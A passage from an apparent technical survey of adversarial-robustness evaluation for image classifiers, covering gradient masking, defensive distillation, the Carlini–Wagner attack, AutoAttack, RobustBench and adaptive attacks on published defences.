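| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 |
| 500, 200, 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The second probability in the lower row is really about e^−300, or 5 × 10^−131. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format that most neural networks use is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the computer stores a zero. The first probability rounds to exactly 1, so all three slopes are zero, and so is the gradient for every pixel. FGSM returns the image unchanged, and PGD stays at its random starting point.

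Multiplying every logit by 100 never changes which one is largest, for the original image or any altered version. Each image's distance d(x) therefore stays the same, and so does the true curve. The measured curve, however, can jump from near zero to the clean accuracy. Shrinking the gradient doesn't affect attacks that use only its signs, as FGSM and PGD do, but these attacks can fail when its components round to zero.

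### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way of training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by training a network to imitate another of the same size. Their method divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 100, for example, the logits 500, 200 and 100 give the probabilities in the upper row of the table. The procedure has four steps:

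1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might come out as 80% a seven and 20% a one.
3. Train a second network to reproduce these probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded probabilities to teach the second network a smoother function, whose output would change less when the image changed slightly. They tested the defence with JSMA, a targeted attack that uses gradients to choose a few pixels at a time and changes them until the network outputs the attacker's chosen label. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed this to the gradients shrinking by a factor of up to 10^30. Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness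 of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also stopped FGSM.

The flaw is in the change of temperature at step 4. During training, the network has to produce confident probabilities from logits divided by 100, so it learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. At T = 1 the logits are no longer scaled down, which gives the case in the lower row of the table.

The first attack to get around this came within days of the FGSM results. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the inputs to the softmax while computing the attack and made two other small changes to a standard method. On MNIST, the modified attack made the network assign a chosen label to 96.4% of images by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of 784.

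### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month later the same two researchers published an attack that avoids the softmax altogether. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change δ that makes the network output a target label t. They solve

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where the first term is the squared Euclidean length of the change and

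f(x′) = max( highest logit of any label other than t − logit of t, −κ )

With κ = 0, the usual setting, f is positive until t has the highest logit and zero from then on. Once the attack has succeeded, it only has to reduce the length of the change. For the logits 500, 200 and 100, with the second label as the target, f is 300. It rises by 1 for each unit added to the first logit and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second, however large the logits are. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, which the computer could round to zero.

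The attack keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 by expressing it as (tanh(w) + 1) ÷ 2 and searching over w. It uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts its own step sizes.

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the network relative to keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the attack stays near the original image and fails. If c is too large, the search moves straight toward the target label and changes the image more than necessary. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes.

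The best choice is usually the smallest c that works, and Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. In their main comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 iterations for each, a total of 200,000 gradient computations per image. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

Carlini and Wagner chose a logit-based version of f, the attack's objective function, after comparing seven versions on undefended networks. With a random target label on MNIST, the logit version succeeded on every image, while a version based on the target's probability succeeded on 55%. The softmax is so flat near the original image that a probability-based objective has little effect there unless c, the constant that multiplies f, is enormous. The average gradient of one such objective was 2^−20 at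 the original image and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example, so a constant large enough for the start of the attack is about 500,000 times too large by the end. Ordinary networks already had this problem, and distillation made it much worse.

The attack also has ℓ∞ and ℓ0 versions. The ℓ∞ version penalizes only the pixel changes that exceed a limit and keeps lowering the limit until the attack fails. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least.

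### What distillation changed

Every version of the attack succeeded on every image, for both ordinary and distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner counted a success at any distance, so the distances are more informative than the 100% success rate. The table shows the average distances for random target labels, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
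|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

An average distance equals the area under a curve of the attack's failure rate against ε, so each pair of columns compares two areas. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST but seems too strong for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by about 80%. The distilled network may have been slightly more robust, or the attack may have been slightly less efficient on it. Either way, the average ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, so forcing a random label took less than the standard budget on average.

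Another experiment separates temperature's effect on the attack from its effect on the network. In the original evaluation, JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, suggesting that higher temperatures made the network more robust. Carlini and Wagner saw the same fall when they ran JSMA on their own distilled networks, but under their ℓ2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

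They also broke the defence without using its gradients. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the target label leads by a margin of κ, which produces adversarial examples that are more likely to fool other networks. Examples made on an ordinary MNIST network fooled the distilled one every time at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks.

Some attacks fail against distillation even when modified to work around the softmax. A version of JSMA that works on logits fails because it gives all logits equal weight. It will not change a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if doing so also raises the least likely label's logit by 15, even though that label has no chance of being predicted. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax should restore FGSM's gradient, yet the attack still failed, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

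According to the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Papernot and colleagues later extended their method to address its numerical instabilities.

### Saturated networks

Distillation made the logits large as a side effect. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) deliberately pushed units throughout the network to extremes. The idea came from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Many parts of a dendrite behave like switches, either far below their threshold or far above it, so a neuron does not simply add up many small inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed such summation for adversarial examples.

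A unit is saturated when its activation function is flat at the current input, so a small change in the input doesn't change the output. A sigmoid unit, whose output runs from 0 to 1, saturates near both ends of that range. A ReLU saturates when its input is negative, because it outputs zero for all negative inputs. Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss that grows with each unit's distance from saturation, and gradually increased the penalty's weight during training.

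The tests used MNIST and FGSM at a single ε of 0.25. A saturated sigmoid network had 97.0% accuracy on clean images and 94.4% under attack. Under the same attack, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy and one trained on FGSM examples had 81.7%. A larger convolutional network kept 98.5%. The saturated networks were not trained on adversarial examples.

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks that targeted a particular wrong label. These attacks usually fooled an ordinary network within 10 iterations, but the saturated network withstood 30 million for some pairs of digits, such as changing a 3 to a 7. L-BFGS, a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed in most cases after 1,000 iterations. Nayebi and Ganguli took these results as further evidence of robustness and linked them to the flatness of the network's output, which hardly changed over long distances between images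 and then switched abruptly.

These results suggest that the search failed. Neither iterative attack limited the size of the change, so the attacker could turn the 3 into an ordinary handwritten 7. The saturated networks were at least 95% accurate on test digits, so they must have labelled most ordinary 7s correctly. Images that met the attacker's goal therefore existed, but 30 million iterations did not find one. Flatness around an image also does not show how far the image must change before its label does.

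Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's components were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network, and the rest were smaller by sixteen orders of magnitude. For 97.9% of the images every component was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged, and the "accuracy under attack" was mostly just clean accuracy measured again.

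The slope of a sigmoid unit is s(1 − s), where s is its output. An input of 40 gives an output that 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the slope is zero. Dividing the input by 10 gives an output of 0.982, which is still nearly saturated, but the slope is now 0.018. To make FGSM work again, Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep, computed the gradient on this modified network and used the resulting perturbation to attack the original network. In the ReLU network the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer's outputs instead.

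The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. Brendel and Bethge had no need of the repaired attack for the ordinary networks.

| Network | Original paper, FGSM | Brendel and Bethge, FGSM | Brendel and Bethge, repaired FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 0 | 2.5 | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 94.4 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU, ordinary | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 94.6 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

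The repaired attack still takes only one step, so the saturated ReLU network's remaining 8.4% could easily be an overestimate. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and acknowledge that their attack might not work on the original networks. But their own networks reproduced the reported accuracies and had similar weight distributions to the original networks, so the same explanation very probably applies to them.

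### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet and added a term to the loss. The new term penalizes the network when an image and its adversarial version produce different logits:

loss = L(x) + λ × D( logits of x, logits of x + δ )

Here δ is the change the attack finds during training, D measures the difference between the two sets of logits, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The paper claimed the best white-box and black-box accuracies of its time. Under targeted attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, it reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training without the pairing term.

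*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the networks released with the defence. The accompanying evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping earlier if it converged.

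At 16/255, the network output the attacker's random target label for 98.6% of images and the correct label for 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the results for budgets from 0 to 16/255 next to those of an ordinary network. Both networks had roughly zero accuracy by 16/255.

The defence's developers accepted these findings but said that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased networks, which they were still investigating. The difference between 27.9% and 0.6% therefore cannot give the exact attack gap in the original evaluation. The 0.6% result does show that the released networks had almost no robustness at that budget. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) later reached the conclusion stated in its title about the wider family of methods.

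Engstrom and colleagues point out that logit pairing differs from the training objective of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. It trains on unaltered images as well as attacked ones, and the attack used in training pushes images toward a particular wrong label instead of maximizing the loss. Both differences weaken the argument that logit pairing prepares the network for the worst case, though neither proves that the method must fail.

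Their plots of the loss around individual test images are more direct evidence. Logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the loss surface bumpier. PGD could still succeed on such a surface, but it needed more steps than on the ordinary network.

### Accuracy against the number of iterations

If an attack needs more steps to succeed on one network than on another, testing both with 20 steps favours the network that needs more. An accuracy-versus-epsilon curve doesn't reveal this, because every point on it can come from an attack that stopped too early. A second curve, of accuracy against the number of steps, makes the problem visible.

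A(k, ε) is the share of images on which the attack finds no error within k iterations and a budget of ε. The usual curve plots A against ε with k fixed, and the companion curve plots A against k with ε fixed.

Dong and colleagues plotted both kinds of curve in their benchmark, counting iterations for white-box attacks and queries for many black-box attacks. They found that the ranking of two models can depend on the number of iterations as well as on ε.

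One long run can provide the whole companion curve if the evaluator records the iteration at which each image is first misclassified. Engstrom and colleagues marked this point on their plots of the loss for a single image. In attacks such as APGD, the step sizes depend on the total number of iterations, so each value of k needs a separate run.

The companion curve shows accuracy at every number of attack iterations, whereas the doubling test compares only two. With logit pairing, accuracy fell further when the attack ran for more than 20 steps. A difference in accuracy between two networks means little unless both companion curves have levelled off.

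On a distilled or saturated network, the cross-entropy gradient is zero from the start, so the curve of accuracy against iterations stays flat near the clean accuracy almost from the first iteration. Nayebi and Ganguli's 30 million iterations did not help because the gradient carried no information. More steps help when an attack is progressing slowly, but a zero gradient requires a different loss or a different way of computing the gradient.

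### Ballot marks and a network with no defence

Machines that count paper ballots have to decide whether a voter has filled in each bubble. *Busting the Paper Ballot* tests how well neural networks doing this would withstand printing altered to make an empty bubble count as filled. The networks were trained for the study, and none comes from a real voting machine.

The images are 40 × 50 pixels, and each is labeled mark or blank. One dataset, Gray-B, contains 42,679 empty or clearly filled bubbles. The other, Gray-C, adds more than 400,000 artificial borderline marks. The researchers trained several networks, including the small convolutional network ResNet-20, on each dataset in the ordinary way. They attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each network had classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

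The table shows ResNet-20's accuracy in percent in the ℓ∞ norm. The "logit loss" is the researchers' repair.

| ε | Gray-C, PGD, cross-entropy | Gray-C, APGD, cross-entropy | Gray-C, APGD, logit loss | Gray-B, APGD, cross-entropy | Gray-B, APGD, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 8/255 | 16.6 | 30.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 16/255 | 16.6 | 64.7 | 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
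| 32/255 | 16.6 | 64.7 | 0 | 100 | 92.1 |
| 64/255 | 16.6 | 64.5 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 255/255 | 16.6 | 64.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At 255/255, the full range of pixel values, accuracy should be zero, but PGD left the Gray-C network at 16.6%, the same as at 4/255. APGD did worse as its budget grew, and on Gray-B it never caused an error.

The cause is the same rounding as in distillation, although nobody had raised the temperature. For one borderline mark, the network's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong label is e^−97.8, or about 3 × 10^−43. This is below 1.2 × 10^−38, where 32-bit numbers begin to lose precision, and the researchers treat it as zero in their calculation. The format can still store such a number, but not accurately, and some software rounds it to zero for speed. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a usable gradient.

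An easy task naturally leads to large logits, because once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss just by making its logits larger. Graphics processors can make the rounding worse because they often use a faster number format with fewer digits. The researchers did not try 64-bit numbers, which can represent far smaller values.

The paper reports that on Gray-B, all 1,000 bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD on ResNet-20, so FGSM should have returned them unchanged. Yet it also reports that FGSM with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy on Gray-B to 0% at 255/255.

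To repair the attack, the researchers replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two logits:

loss = logit of the wrong label − logit of the correct label

This is an untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's f, without the margin κ. The researchers derived it from the DLR loss, part of AutoAttack, which needs at least three labels. As in the 2016 attack, the slopes are 1 and −1 however large the logits are. APGD with the new loss reduced the Gray-C network's accuracy to 0% even at 4/255. The researchers did not rerun PGD with it, so the repair is demonstrated only for APGD.

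On Gray-B, the new loss changed the measured accuracy little up to 16/255, even though the cross-entropy gradient was zero. A zero gradient makes a test uninformative, but this network turned out to be about as hard to fool at small budgets as it had appeared in the failed test.

The failed attack also distorted the comparison between networks. Under cross-entropy APGD at 16/255 on Gray-C, ResNet-20 had the highest accuracy of the six classifiers tested, at 64.7%. Four others scored about 50%, and a Transformer called Twins scored 0%. When the attack used the logit loss instead, the scores of those four barely changed, but ResNet-20 fell to joint last.

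The study claims to be the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defence. Finding gradients of exactly zero in such classifiers may well be new, but Carlini and Wagner, comparing attack objectives, had already shown probability-based attacks failing on ordinary networks because the softmax was too flat.

The researchers then printed the altered empty bubbles, scanned them and passed them through a network that removes printing noise. At 16/255, ResNet-20 got all of these bubbles wrong before printing and 96.2% right afterwards. The 96.2% figure is probably too high, because the attack did not account for the printer or the noise-removing network. Accuracy after printing also rose to 99.6% at 32/255, although true accuracy under attack cannot rise as epsilon grows.

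## About fifty defences retested with AutoAttack

Researchers found most of the failed evaluations above by studying one defence closely and building an attack for it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) instead ran the same set of four attacks, which they called AutoAttack, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, without tuning the attacks to any one defence.

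### Claimed and retested accuracy

Of these classifiers, 49 are deterministic: they always give the same image the same label. Under AutoAttack, 48 of them had lower accuracy than their papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. The table shows some examples, in percent.

| Defence | Test | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearization | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
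| Extra unlabelled training images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| Feature Scatter | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 52.4 | 18.50 |
| Kernelized manifold mapping | MNIST, 0.3 | 64.25 | 0.00 |

Local linearization is the only exception. Its developers had already attacked it with a PGD variant that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, far more computation than AutoAttack uses.

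The retest changed the ranking as well as the scores. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the five highest published accuracies under attack ranged from 58.6% to 68.7%. Only one of those five networks, which was trained with extra unlabelled images, scored above the plain PGD-trained network's 44.04% in the retest. The other four fell below 37%, so anyone who chose a defence by its published accuracy would probably have done better with the plain PGD-trained network.

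Of the 25 networks in that group, 16 lost less than 6 points, 9 lost more than 11, and none fell in between. The small drops look like ordinary adversarial training that was first tested with slightly too weak an attack, while the large ones look more like gradient masking.

Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks. Several researchers did not reply or could not supply a model, and their defences may well have been weaker than the ones in the study.

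Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized classifiers, averaging 20 gradients at each step of the attack. In all nine, accuracy was lower than originally claimed, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The largest drop was from 47.6% to 9.9%, although the 47.6% is estimated from the original paper's results at other budgets.

### Step size and loss

Most of the original evaluations used PGD or weaker versions of it. Croce and Hein blame two of PGD's usual settings, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

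To study the effect of step size, they ran 1,000 iterations of PGD on robust networks with seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, at a value that depended on the step size. Only the smallest steps kept making progress for longer, and they ended up no better. In a wider comparison, the best step size varied between networks. A flat curve of accuracy against iterations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a badly chosen step size can also flatten it.

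Large logits make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero, the same fault that undid defensive distillation. One CIFAR-10 network in the retest had 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% under an attack that used this loss. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. The network's developers had claimed only 43.17%, so they had evidently noticed the problem.

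### How APGD chooses its step

Two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of APGD. It starts with a step of 2ε, which can carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints it then decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, the published formula puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

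- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. The large early steps explore the whole permitted region, and the smaller later steps refine the best candidate. At ε = 8/255 the step starts at 16/255, and eight halvings would reduce it to a sixteenth of 1/255. The user sets only the number of iterations.

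Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum, which carries over part of the previous step). With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. When it clearly lost, it was mostly to PGD with a constant step of 2ε, which works badly on most other networks. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss surface so much that large jumps across it work better than gradual ascent.

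### The DLR loss

The second version of APGD uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(logit of the correct label − highest other logit) ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The logits 5, 2 and 1 from the discussion of distillation, with the first label correct, give

−(5 − 2) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.75

Multiplying every logit by 100 gives

−(500 − 200) ÷ (500 − 100) = −0.75

Rescaling the logits doesn't change the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss for any image, so its gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't change either. DLR becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest logit. The same rescaling reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.066 to a value stored as zero. Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still disable it.

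AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which replaces "highest other logit" with the logit of a chosen wrong label. The denominator also has to change. If the target in the example were the third label, the original denominator would give −(5 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = −1, and the result would not change for as long as that label remained third. The targeted form therefore subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator, so it needs at least four labels.

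Targeted APGD runs once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10. On Feature Scatter, these nine runs reduced accuracy to 37.29%, while untargeted DLR with five random restarts reduced it only to 48.96%.

The next table gives the average accuracy under each combination of method and loss. The PGD row is for the version that did best most often, which uses momentum and a step size of ε/4.

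| | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers average accuracy under attack by about four to five points, and adapting the step size lowers it by one or two, so the choice of loss had weakened the attack more than the choice of step size.

### FAB and Square

The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat near the current image and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. AutoAttack counts the result only if the change is no larger than ε. FAB also runs against nine targets, because considering every label at every step would take too much computation and memory on ImageNet.

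Square uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image, checks the classifier's scores after each one, and keeps only the changes that help the attacker. AutoAttack runs it for up to 5,000 tries per image.

The four attacks fail on different networks, as these accuracies in percent show.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
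| Extra unlabelled images | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Feature Scatter | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

APGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most reliable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of them, while each of the others was at least 58 points behind on some network. FAB found no adversarial examples on k-winners-take-all, a defence whose output jumps as the image changes. On MNIST, Square did at least as well as the other three on every network.

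Two MNIST networks give some idea of how much AutoAttack still overestimates accuracy. Specialized attacks eventually lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network in Mądry and colleagues' public contest to 88.00%. If the 88.50% above is for the same network, it is about half a point too high. The other network's true accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 points too high, while its developers had measured 96.38%, which is at least 2.42 points too high.

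### Order, cost and warnings

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order: APGD with cross-entropy loss, APGD with DLR loss, FAB and Square. Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. This gives the worst result for each image without further computation on images already misclassified.

An image that withstands every attack goes through 1,000 iterations of APGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 queries by Square, for a total of at least 6,900 passes through the network and 1,900 gradient computations. An image that fails under the first attack needs at most about 100 of each, so the most robust networks take the longest to test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for a CIFAR-10 network with 62.82% robust accuracy. Over four runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02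 points. The test is therefore repeatable, but it could still miss the same vulnerable images every time.

The software warns the user that it cannot reliably test models that behave randomly, have zero gradients, or solve an optimization problem for every image they classify. It also warns that Square has outperformed the gradient-based attacks when Square lowers the accuracy remaining after those attacks by more than 0.2 points.

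That last warning came from the k-winners-take-all result. Square had improved on the other attacks by more than 10 points against that defence, so Croce and colleagues reran it with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the original overstatement, but its figure was still at least 11 points too high.

### RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It does not accept the three kinds of model that trigger the warnings. Entrants must have a public paper and give the organizers the trained network to test. The budgets are the usual 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, where the test uses a fixed set of 5,000 images. A separate column gives each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack.

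In the 2021 edition of the paper, the leading ℓ∞ entry on CIFAR-10 was a network from March of that year by Rebuffi and colleagues, with 66.56% robust and 92.23% clean accuracy. The same group led in ℓ2 with 82.32%. Scores have since risen. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, retested several leading networks and measured 74.1% on CIFAR-10 for a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. The best on ImageNet was a 2024 network by Amini and colleagues, at 58.5%. Wang's measurements may differ from the leaderboard's.

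The developers of the three leading entries of 2021 added another attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack. This lowered robust accuracy only slightly, from 66.58% to 66.56% for the first entry, from 65.88% to 65.87% for the second and from 64.64% to 64.58% for the third. These differences amount to between one and six test images, too few to change the order.

### For and against a fixed test

Without a common test, the people who build a defence also choose and tune the attack on it. Croce and Hein found flawed evaluations even where researchers had tried to follow the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. RobustML, an earlier website, relied on outsiders to submit attacks, and too few did. With a fixed test such as AutoAttack, developers no longer tune the attack, and scores are comparable across defences. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and some defences that withstand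 it fail against attacks adapted to them.

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues object that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because a simple detector can spot them. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and trained a detector on the frequency patterns in its internal activations. The detector missed 0.33% of AutoAttack's images, 47% of DeepFool's and about 41% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also doubt that results on small images carry over to larger ones, because a detector that saw only the images missed 11% of AutoAttack's changes to ImageNet pictures at 32×32 and 4.3% at 64×64.

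DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have an advantage in this comparison because they look for the smallest change that works, which is tiny on an undefended network, while AutoAttack can use the whole perturbation budget. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easier to detect. But none of these attacks was designed to avoid the detector, and the detector-based defence in Zimmermann and colleagues' study collapsed once the attack was adapted to its detector. The objection is a good reason to doubt that 8/255 describes a realistic attacker, but it does not make the measured accuracy wrong, since a detectable change within ε still fools the classifier.

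*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, doesn't use AutoAttack for its main results because AutoAttack reduces nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. It uses FGSM and PGD instead, which spread the scores out, but some of the spread may come from attacks that failed. Running AutoAttack at a smaller ε would separate the networks without this problem.

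*VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for including no ordinary networks for comparison, so that readers cannot see how much clean accuracy is lost in making a network robust. The 2021 CIFAR-10 table did include one, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, so the criticism is slightly overstated. Liu and colleagues' objection to scoring at a single ε also applies to RobustBench. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also uses a combined attack, but a program chooses its parts, whereas Croce and Hein chose the parts of AutoAttack by hand.

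### Shortcuts

A full run can take half a day. Researchers can shorten it by attacking only a quarter of the test images, cutting APGD from 100 iterations to 40 or leaving out FAB, but each shortcut affects the result differently.

Using 2,500 random CIFAR-10 images instead of 10,000 only widens the sampling error. At 75% accuracy, the margin grows from ±0.8 points to ±1.7.

Cutting the iterations will usually raise the measured accuracy, but not necessarily for every image, because APGD's checkpoints depend on the length of the run. The first comes at iteration 9 of 40 instead of 22 of 100, so the short run takes a different path and may occasionally succeed where the long one fails. The difference in measured accuracy can be small on some networks. Croce and colleagues used 20 iterations and three target labels on networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, and their results were on average within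 0.5 points of the full test, though half a point is most of the gap between first and second place on the 2021 leaderboard.

Leaving out FAB can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged. For the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the 2020 retest at 8/255, APGD with targeted DLR alone came within 0.3 points of all four attacks together, so FAB can't have added more than that. But on the defence bilateral adversarial training, FAB reduced accuracy to 31.19%, APGD to 33.61%, and the full set to 29.35%. Leaving out FAB matters most for networks with misleading gradients.

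Wang's defence is a network of that kind. It replaces a classifier's last layer with one that measures distances to a typical example of each class, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. Wang acknowledges that this obstructs gradient attacks, so he runs APGD on two smoother substitutes for the network and Square on the network itself. He does not run FAB.

Under this test, Bartoldson and colleagues' network improves from 74.1% to 76.4%. Wang attacked the original and modified versions with the same settings, but a larger attack gap on the modified version could still account for the 2.3-point improvement.

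## Defences that passed standard attacks and failed adapted ones

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, since a fixed set of attacks cannot exploit the peculiarities of one defence the way an adaptive attack can. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it and no limits except those of the stated threat model, such as the norm and ε. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

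### Thirteen defences retested in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no developers tried adaptive attacks on their defences in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers picked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of these defences came with an adaptive evaluation, but the researchers reduced the accuracy of every one well below the original claim. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

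Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Developers commonly made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without refitting it to their own.

One defence combines many yes-or-no classifiers through an error-correcting code. Its developers wrongly took the fall in accuracy as ε grew as evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in the defence's implementation, left it out of their attack and used Carlini and Wagner's logit loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255, this reduced accuracy from the claimed 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong label in turn, from five random starts, reduced it to below 5%.

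### A loss matched to the model

"The Odds are Odd", a 2019 defence, tries to detect adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. It starts from the lead of the predicted label, which is its logit minus the logit of some other label, and measures how much of that lead disappears when it adds random noise to the image:

shift = lead on the image − average lead on noisy copies of the image

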